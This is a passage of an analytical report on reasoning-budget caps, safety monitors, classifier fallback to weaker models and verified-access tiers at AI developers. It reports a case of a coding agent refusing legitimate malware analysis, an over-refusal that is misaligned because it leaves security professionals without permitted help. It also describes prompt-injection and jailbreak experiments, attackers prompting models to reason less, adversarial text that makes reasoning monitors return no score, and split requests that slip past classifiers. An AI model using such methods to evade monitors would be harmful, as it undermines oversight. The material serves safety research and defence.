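Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested this on general knowledge. They gave 14 reasoning models three sets of questions, without letting them look anything up, and varied how long the models reasoned before answering. Varying reasoning length is closer to a reasoning budget in the narrow sense than AISI's totals. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude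 Sonnet 4 rose by less than 2% with nearly three times the reasoning. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 improved by 3% to 5% between low and medium effort and not at all between medium and high.

Very small budgets did lower scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 models scored over 6% higher on one set of questions with a budget of 1,024 tokens than with 256, because at 256 they often couldn't finish reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain. To withhold facts this way, an operator would have to limit the budget to a few hundred tokens, and the model would still get many of the answers right.

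Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that reasoning can't supply some facts. Arbitrary facts, such as a particular person's birthday, can't be worked out from other knowledge, so no amount of reasoning will produce one that the model didn't learn in training. The argument doesn't apply to answers a model can derive from what it knows, including much of science.

Longer reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. In most of the tests, Zhao and colleagues told the models to answer only when sure. More reasoning led OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to guess more often. On one set of questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. A low budget may thus make a model more likely to decline to answer instead of guessing, which would help anyone relying on its facts, including an attacker.

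None of this is direct evidence about weapons. Zhao and colleagues included no biology or chemistry tests, and HealthBench is about patient care. Larger budgets improved answers to the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam even when the models received no feedback, which is a reason not to generalise too far. Help with planning or interpretation might therefore depend on the budget much more than recall does.

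Feedback is slower in laboratory work than in cybersecurity. An agent can test an exploit in seconds, but a person trying to find out why a culture died may have to repeat the experiment and wait days for the result. More tokens can't shorten the wait, and AISI expects compute to help less where feedback is delayed or noisy. Computational work in biology, such as predicting how a protein will behave, gives faster feedback and may be more like coding. An operator therefore can't infer a token cap for biology from cybersecurity results.

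### Why a cap goes out of date

A cap that holds back one model may hardly affect the next. AISI has capped one series of cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Seven months later, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take a person more than eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

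This is hard to reconcile with AISI's later estimate that the best models have a horizon of about two hours at 2.5 million tokens. Both results are far above 16 minutes, but neither is precise, because six tasks are very few and a model can fail at some shorter tasks while succeeding at longer ones.

AISI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a cap delays capabilities. Cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million shortens the horizon from about 14 hours to 2, a factor of seven. Before Mythos Preview, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, after which the best capped model would match today's best uncapped model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of this trend, so the delay may be shorter.

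McFadyen and colleagues break the improvement down into reach (which tasks a model can solve at all), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how many tokens a solution takes). They compared ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 cyber challenges. In their fitted results, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to be able to solve a given challenge. On challenges within a model's reach, the success rate rose by about 22 points.

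A cap on output loosens most directly when models become more efficient. McFadyen and colleagues compared efficiency on the 27 challenges that every model could solve. The newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, a drop of 0.396 on a log10 scale. A cap would have had to fall by about 60% in a year to stay equally tight on these challenges. Even that cut would not have offset the newer models' ability to solve challenges that the older ones failed at every budget tested.

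Newer models also gain more from a large budget. AISI found that the growth trend in the best models' horizon is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This could mislead an operator who judges a cap by the difference between a model's capped and uncapped performance. That difference may widen from one model to the next, making the cap seem more effective even though the capped models are also becoming more dangerous.

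Progress is uneven across tasks. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found no significant improvement in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Capabilities can also change without a new model name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview a short time apart, and only the later one completed the industrial control attack.

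A single token cap can also restrict a weaker model more than a stronger one. On the circuit design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 0.75 out of 1 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A cap of 20 million tokens per task would interrupt the average GLM-5.3 run but not the average Astra run.

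### Trading inference compute for training compute

The size of a cut in reasoning budget can be measured by the reduction in training that would have weakened the model by the same amount. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute to get the same performance. This is close to Ord's rule of thumb, which uses 0.7, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed international limits on training compute, but the estimate is not an official MIRI position.

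His own data suggest a somewhat lower number. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 powers of ten. He also cites in support an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which ranges from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100.

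If a developer replaces a model with one that used ten times the training compute, an operator who wants to hold the new model to the old one's performance would have to lower a cap of 10 million tokens to about 400,000 using the factor of 25, or about 700,000 using the factor of 14. This assumes that performance is still rising with tokens at those budgets, but Ruiloba Portilla found that it eventually levels off for every generation of models.

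Unlike AISI, he found no consistent trend over time in how much models gain from each extra token. The difference may come from the tests, since he used mostly mathematics and science questions, while AISI's clearest results come from agents working on cyber tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is in both datasets, McFadyen and colleagues saw almost no trend either.

The exchange rate also depends on the difficulty of the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger of which took nine times as much compute to train. On scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. If difficult cyberattacks resemble scientific programming, a token allowance that helps a small model only a little could help a large one a great deal.

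## What smaller budgets do to refusals and safety monitors

A smaller reasoning budget can make a model worse at a harmful task but also more likely to attempt it. A model trained to refuse some requests may use its hidden reasoning to work out what the user wants and whether a rule forbids it. If the operator cuts that reasoning short, the model has less chance to recognize that it should refuse. Cutting the budget of a safety monitor, an automated system that checks requests and answers for signs of harm, carries a similar risk if the monitor is a reasoning model.

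### OpenAI's tests in January 2025

OpenAI published an early test of this effect, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, in January 2025. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, and recorded how often each attack succeeded when they asked for more or less reasoning effort. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

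Most of the tests had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. Results were similar when the attacker planted instructions on a web page the model was reading, and in most settings enough reasoning stopped the attack completely.

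The multiplication attack also failed at the lowest compute levels, apparently because the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted. As compute increased, the attack's success rate rose at first, then fell. So a small budget can stop an attack by leaving the model unable to carry it out, but a somewhat larger one may let the model follow the attacker's instructions without giving it enough compute to resist them.

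Results on harmful requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to 60 questions that violated OpenAI's policies. Safety, scored on the worst tenth of each model's responses to each question, rose almost steadily with compute. But another AI system that rewrote harmful questions and learned from its failures succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. They attribute this to dual-use questions. Once a rewritten request no longer shows a harmful purpose, answering it may not break OpenAI's rules, and more time to think about the rules doesn't help if they permit the answer.

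Forty people attacked o1-preview at five compute levels without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each one at the other four levels.

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

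Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Each level had only 20 successes, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little.

Zaremba and colleagues found that attackers could also prompt a model to reason less, which made other attacks more effective, especially against o1-mini. An operator who lowers the reasoning budget for everyone may be giving attackers this advantage without their having to prompt for it.

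### Later tests of reasoning length

The most direct later test of a reasoning budget supports OpenAI's finding. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory reported it in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*. They started with models of 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters that Aggarwal and Welleck's method had trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. They then trained the models further, using a reward based on both safety and the right length. The training prompts came from SafeChain, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025 to make reasoning models safer while preserving their skill in mathematics and coding.

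The Argonne researchers then gave the models 60 jailbreak prompts with 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens of reasoning. Answers became safer as the reasoning got longer. The researchers also tried saving computation by storing the models' parameters with less precision. At 512 tokens, cutting the precision to four bits per parameter lowered the share of safe answers from 40% to 10%, while cutting it to eight bits lowered it by only 3 to 7 points. The models are small, and they answered each prompt only once at each length. Their training also taught them to plan for a short length, so a cap that interrupts a model partway through its reasoning could have a different effect.

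*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, by Ri, Panigrahi and Arora at Princeton, gives reason to expect a smaller effect. They tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, sampling 32 answers to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority response, whether refusing or complying, was the same in both settings. Where reasoning did change the majority response, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. Turning reasoning off would therefore make the first three models refuse more often and gpt-oss-20b refuse less often.

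Ri and colleagues also found that the models largely settled on refusing or complying very early. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first reasoning token predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, they cut the reasoning off at different points and sampled eight answers from each. They measured disagreement among those answers as:

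disagreement = 4 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the share of answers that refuse, so the measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After a fifth of the usual reasoning, average disagreement was below 0.2 for every model, and 0.2 is roughly the value when one answer in twenty differs from the rest. In a sentence-by-sentence check, only 15% to 34% of the reasoning samples, depending on the model, swung between refusing and complying. Of these swings, 71% to 92% had no significant effect on the final answer.

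*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) also suggests that the start of the reasoning can affect whether a model refuses. On some prompts, distilled models (which learn from a stronger model's outputs) refused after one opening sentence but complied after another with a similar meaning. If most of the decision forms this early, a cap that removes only later reasoning may barely affect refusals.

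The effect of reasoning can also differ within a single family of models. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, including requests about cyberattacks, crime and privacy. They also compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier, but it made mid-sized models safer, with more refusals and answers that were less usable. They attribute the largest model's result to an excessive tendency to help, because it often treated a malicious goal as a reasonable assumption. The comparison included only one model of that size, so the cause could equally be something else about how its developer trained it.

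### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Turning reasoning off removes the early steps in which a model may recognise harm, while shortening it may leave those steps intact. SafeRBench therefore can't show what happens when an operator lowers a budget from 4,000 tokens to 1,000.

Changing the requested budget can also fail to change how much a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias that accessed its models through an intermediary service, found that GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 reasoning tokens whether the requested ceiling was 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen3 model averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens at every setting, including zero. A safety test that compared these settings without counting tokens could show no effect only because the amount of reasoning had hardly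 changed.

But even with perfect measurements, the results could differ, because reasoning can help a model recognise what the user intends and can also help it produce a better answer once it has started to comply. Across the 19 models in SafeRBench, the models that recognised harmful intent more often also gave much less risky answers, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This doesn't prove that recognition caused the safer answers, since careful training could produce both. On cybersecurity and privacy requests, models often detected the intent to attack and still gave some of the most usable answers in the test.

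Cutting a model's reasoning is likely to make it less safe if it reliably refuses requests it recognizes as dangerous. If it tends to help with those requests anyway, the cut may make it safer by weakening its answers.

### Compliance and usefulness

SafeRBench separately measures how often a model complies with harmful requests and how useful its answers are when it does, a difference that a single safety score can hide. Qwen3-8B gave no explicit refusal to 70% of harmful requests, compared with 54% for Qwen3-4B. But its responses were less practical to carry out, scoring 20.9 out of 100 against 26.7 for Qwen3-4B. If the refusals all scored zero, the remaining responses averaged about 30 for Qwen3-8B and 49 for Qwen3-4B. SafeRBench detects refusals by looking for set phrases, so Qwen3-8B may have declined some of the other requests in different words.

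For an attacker with a particular goal, the two quantities combine as follows:

chance of harm per request = chance the model complies × chance its answer leads to success

The table applies this to an invented example. With a full budget, the model complies with 10% of harmful requests, and half of its answers lead to success. A lower budget doubles compliance to 20%. OpenAI's human testers saw about the same change between their highest and lowest levels.

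| Invented case | Complies | Succeeds if the model complies | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either task, full budget | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Writing an exploit, low budget | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| Recalling a fact, low budget | 20% | 45% | 9% |

The lower budget reduces harm from exploit writing by two fifths because the answers become much less useful. It nearly doubles the harm from recall, where the answers are almost as useful as before. A budget cut reduces harm only if usefulness falls by a larger factor than compliance rises. If compliance doubles, usefulness has to fall by more than half.

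The extra requests that a model accepts at a low budget may differ from those it accepts at any budget. They could include requests whose harmful purpose takes some reasoning to see, so an operator should test how useful the model's answers to these extra requests are instead of relying on an average.

The difference between the two tasks matches the capability curves described earlier, which fall steadily for cybersecurity but stay nearly flat for recall. For both tasks, an operator would reject the lower budget if they measured only refusals and accept it if they measured only capability.

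### Monitors that reason

Many operators use a separate model as a monitor to check requests or answers. A monitor that reasons takes longer and costs more, so operators have a reason to limit its budget too. A monitor can work well with very little reasoning if its developer trains it to reason briefly. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained monitors at NVIDIA from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained some on full explanations averaging about 300 tokens and others on one-sentence versions averaging about 15.

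A monitor's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the monitor misses harmful content or flags harmless content. On standard safety tests, both kinds of monitor scored 0.841. Each check took 35% longer with one sentence of reasoning than with none, and 171% longer with unrestricted reasoning.

The short monitor did worse on custom policies, such as a ban on financial or tax advice, or a rule that permits graphic descriptions in a legal setting. It scored 0.854 on these, compared with 0.878 for full reasoning and 0.845 for a monitor trained without reasoning. An operator's rules on dual-use security work may be more like these custom policies than like a standard list of harmful topics, because the monitor has to apply detailed exceptions. Short reasoning may therefore be less adequate for dual-use security requests, which matter most here, though Sreedhar and colleagues didn't test them.

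Cutting off a monitor designed to reason at length is much more dangerous. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful. With a cap of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid score, because they used all the tokens on hidden reasoning and returned empty replies. With 500 tokens, o3 and o4-mini scored every prompt and Gemini scored 99%, and each model's scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

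The operator's software determines what happens after an empty reply. Leong's software initially counted missing scores as unsafe, which made several models appear to flag everything. A system that counted them as safe would let every harmful prompt through without an error message.

A budget can also look adequate on ordinary traffic and fail on attacks. Leong fitted this curve to the share of prompts for which o3 returned a valid score:

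share with a valid score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *T*₅₀)))

*T* is the cap in tokens, *T*₅₀ is the cap at which half the prompts receive a valid score, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. For simple harmless prompts, *T*₅₀ was 46 and *k* was 0.173. For harmful prompts with text added to defeat a monitor, *T*₅₀ was 117 and *k* was 0.047. At a cap of 60 tokens, the curves give valid scores for about 92% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the harmful ones, so an operator who tested the monitor only on simple harmless prompts would think it was working.

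Reaching a valid score 90% of the time took about 59 tokens for the harmless prompts and 164 for the harmful ones. These figures come from one model and one scoring prompt, and the harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in length as well as content. A larger cap doesn't always help, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts even with at least 200 tokens.

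Leong's results are compatible with NVIDIA's because Sreedhar and colleagues trained their monitor to finish its reasoning in one sentence, while Leong cut models off before they had finished. An operator who wants a monitor that uses little compute should therefore train one to reason briefly rather than tightly cap a general reasoning model's budget.

### Which budgets to cut

In cybersecurity, the operator should cut the total tokens available for a task and leave the reasoning before each reply largely alone. The large capability gains AISI found came from millions of tokens spread over a run, whereas the Argonne researchers saw safety change between 512 and 3,600 tokens of reasoning. A model capped at 10 million tokens per task can still use thousands for each decision about whether to refuse.

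That protection has to last throughout the task, because a harmful purpose may emerge only gradually. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that models refuse less often when they must infer the harmful purpose from a long text. More reasoning effort improved refusals but did not eliminate unsafe answers.

Cutting the reasoning budget is a poor defense against requests that mainly require recall, including some in biology. Zhao and colleagues' tests suggest that only a cap of a few hundred tokens would noticeably weaken recall, and a cap that low could also remove the reasoning that some models use to refuse. The operator would do better to keep that reasoning and rely on refusals and monitors.

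A monitor needs a reasoning budget separate from the user's, so that lowering the user's limit doesn't weaken the check. The operator should set the monitor's budget by testing it on both harmful and ordinary prompts, and allow full reasoning where the policy has complicated exceptions. If the monitor returns no score, the system should hold the request until another check succeeds.

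## Reducing capability only for flagged requests

An operator can try to weaken a model only for requests that look dangerous, rather than for everyone. OpenAI has done this in cybersecurity, and Anthropic does it in cybersecurity and biology. When an automated check flags a request, a less capable model answers it. Neither company's documentation on these safeguards describes keeping the same model and cutting its reasoning budget instead. Both approaches depend on the automated check, and because attackers are rare, nearly everyone it flags may be innocent.

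### From a score to a response

A safety classifier estimates how likely a request is to fall into a restricted category, and a rule then turns that estimate into a response. If scores run from 0 to 1, an operator might give full service below 0.3, a reduced reasoning budget between 0.3 and 0.6, a weaker model between 0.6 and 0.9, and a refusal above 0.9. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that the safeguards its members use or study include scaling the response to the level of concern detected.

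A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also more innocent ones. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it set a larger one than usual for Claude Fable 5, a very capable model released to the public in June 2026.

For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use includes fixing known flaws. The classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests, with a safety margin that also blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones.

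Requests to find software flaws are hard to sort. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Requests that lead to either kind may look identical, and nobody knows how well hidden a flaw is until someone has found it. Limiting capability may therefore work better than sorting requests. An operator could let the model search any code with a budget large enough to find the easy flaws but usually too small to find the hardest ones. Giving the search to an older model has a similar effect.

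Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and memory as well as the user's message, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a flag. The classifiers can also interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the weaker model can then continue from what Fable 5 had already written. A late flag therefore withholds less of Fable 5's capability than an early one. A classifier that judges each request alone can also miss a harmful task made up of harmless-looking requests.

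### Handing flagged requests to a weaker model

Fallback means sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. OpenAI used it with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that looked for suspicious activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity. OpenAI expected to reroute a very small portion of traffic but acknowledged that legitimate work might sometimes set off the monitors.

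At first, OpenAI's checks applied mostly to whole accounts, and a customer could regain the stronger model by joining a verified-access programme. The company planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases. Its request logs showed which model had answered, and it was still adding notices to its products.

In June 2026, OpenAI described a different arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which the user waits while an additional automated check runs and OpenAI then either continues the answer or withholds it. The user can instead retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. OpenAI says the control won't switch models without telling the user. If an account sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the extra check on all its requests, including those on unrelated subjects.

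When Anthropic launched Fable 5, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later moved the biology and chemistry fallback to the more capable Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's estimate at launch that fallback would occur in under 5% of sessions.

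Anthropic adjusts these rules to each model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions itself because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so it passes dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

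Bricken and colleagues note that a developer who sets up a fallback from Fable 5 may turn off reasoning for the weaker model's attempt, which is the closest thing to a reasoning cut in any of this documentation. Because the developer makes that choice, it doesn't restrain a developer who wants to misuse the model. An operator could cap reasoning without announcing it, so the lack of documentation doesn't prove that nobody does.

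### How fallback differs from a smaller budget

Falling back to a weaker model can reduce the knowledge available as well as the quality of reasoning. A cap on reasoning barely affects recall, whereas an older model may lack a relevant fact entirely. Fallback may therefore withhold more than a cap does in biology. It also avoids the danger that a short reasoning budget will weaken refusals, because the weaker model can reason at full length about whether to refuse and has its own safety checks.

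Fallback also makes uplift easier to limit. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker whose request goes there from the start gains almost nothing from the release of Fable 5. To get the same assurance from a reduced budget on Fable 5, the operator would first have to measure what the model can do within that budget. A token cap also becomes less restrictive as models become more efficient, because they can do more with the same number of tokens. With a fixed fallback model, the available capability increases only if the operator chooses a stronger fallback, as Anthropic did for biology.

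An operator can adjust a reasoning budget more finely than fallback to a weaker model, which offers only as many capability levels as there are models in service. Fallback also requires the operator to keep older models running, and on its own it doesn't limit how many tokens the weaker model uses. In AISI's tests, using a large number of tokens made attacks much more likely to succeed. An operator could combine the two methods by sending a flagged task to a weaker model and capping its total tokens.

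The fallback model may not be weak enough. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for Mythos 5.2 and for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but with safeguards designed for approved users.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, no safeguards | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 89.6% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
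| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% | 79.1% |

Falling back from Mythos 5.2 to an unrestricted Opus 5.5 would lower scores on the three tests by only 2.5 to 8.7 percentage points. Anthropic's actual fallback for Fable 5 probably withholds more capability, because it uses models older than Opus 5.5 and keeps their safeguards on. But Opus 5.5 beats Mythos 5.1 on all three tests, so an operator that upgraded its fallback to each new mid-range model could soon give flagged users abilities it had recently restricted to approved organisations.

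### Why most flagged users are innocent

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of an operator's 10 million users are malicious, and the classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would flag 90 malicious users and about 50,000 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
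| Innocent | about 50,000 | about 9,950,000 | 9,999,900 |

Only about 1 flagged user in 560 is malicious. More generally:

share of flagged users who are malicious = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of all users who are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would barely help, since it would add only 10 malicious users to the roughly 50,000 users flagged. Cutting false alarms by 85%, to a rate of 0.075%, would help much more, making about 1 flagged user in 84 malicious. For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one innocent user in 111,000.

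Even when the average false-alarm rate is low, false alarms can also be concentrated in particular professions. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million users work in cybersecurity and all the false alarms fall on them. The classifier then wrongly flags half of them, although its average false-alarm rate is only 0.5%. This example is extreme, but an engineer testing a company's defences does send requests that resemble an attacker's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made legitimate security work harder.

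Because so many flagged users are innocent, the response to a flag needs to be tolerable to them. The best argument for a reduced reasoning budget is that it still gives a wrongly flagged engineer some help.

### When a reduced answer is better than a refusal

The strength of this argument depends on how much innocent users lose from each response and how much harm it prevents. Suppose an innocent user loses 10 units from a wrong refusal and 1 from a wrongly reduced answer. Refusing an attacker prevents all the harm a full answer would have caused. Reducing the budget prevents two fifths of it, roughly the same share as the 10-million-token cap prevented in the earlier example based on AISI's hypothetical figures.

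With 556 innocent users flagged for every attacker, refusing them all causes a loss of 5,560 units, while reducing all their reasoning budgets causes a loss of 556. The best response depends on how much harm the attacker would have done.

| Harm from one attacker with full service | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 1,400 units | Full service |
| About 1,400 to 8,300 | Reduced budget |
| Above about 8,300 | Refusal |

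A reduced budget is best when the potential harm is moderate. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, then even though nearly everyone refused is innocent, refusal is better because a reduced budget would still leave three fifths of the expected harm.

The middle row disappears if a reduced answer is too costly. In this example, a reduced budget is never the best response once it costs an innocent user more than 4 units, which is two fifths of the cost of a refusal. The general condition is:

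cost of a reduced answer ÷ cost of a refusal < share of harm that the reduction prevents

A reduced budget is worthwhile only if it takes away proportionally more from attackers than from innocent users. This condition doesn't depend on the share of users who are malicious. Because malicious users are rare, every restriction burdens many innocent users for each attacker it hinders, but that by itself is not a reason to choose a reduced budget over a refusal.

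Capping reasoning on flagged requests plausibly does little harm to people with casual questions, since they rarely need much computation. But professionals often need the same long, difficult work as an attacker, so capping the reasoning on an exploit weakens an authorised penetration tester about as much as an intruder.

Reports from professionals suggest that refusals do hinder legitimate work, though these individual accounts don't show how common the problem is. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help analyse malware that targeted Claude Code itself. The agent refused and pointed to Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic later classed taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use in its categories for Fable 5. A shorter analysis would probably have been more useful than the refusal, if the reader knew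 it might be incomplete.

### Narrowing the biology classifier

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms but thought misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help they couldn't get elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

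Biology requests are hard to divide into safe and dangerous ones because useful research often involves dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm can present a dangerous task as this sort of research.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

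The 85% figure covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't measure the change in the false-alarm rate. Anthropic didn't publish that rate or the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. It said only that it had verified the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research content. The update helped ordinary users, but it is hard to tell how much it reduced protection.

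Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 after the update. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company itself could still use its strongest models on such problems. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from Mythos and Opus models used in combination, and notes that life-science research tasks were then blocked in the company's most capable model.

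Opus 5 may still be good enough for many of these researchers, and Anthropic says it should give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable 5 passes on. But if the weaker model is nearly as good for drug design, it may be nearly as good for misuse too. An operator has to measure how much less useful it is for each, because the case for fallback depends on the difference.

### Verified access

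Verifying users can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If 90% of the 50,000 wrongly flagged users in the earlier example proved that their work was legitimate, 5,000 would remain. About 1 in 57 of the remaining flagged users would be malicious, up from 1 in 560. The operator could treat these unverified users more strictly and give verified users more help.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer tiers of verified access, which give people more freedom if they provide evidence about their identity and work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak has two.

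| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some general models |
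| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Authorised offensive testing, with access to specialised cybersecurity models |

The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government and sets no deadline. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, must show that the organisation has a security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic limits Red Team Access to 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access to 25.

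Both companies also try to stop people from stealing or lending approved accounts. An individual applying to Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. An organisation's Daybreak access doesn't extend to its customers. Anthropic also restricts external use by default, but can separately approve some services for customers and some defensive products.

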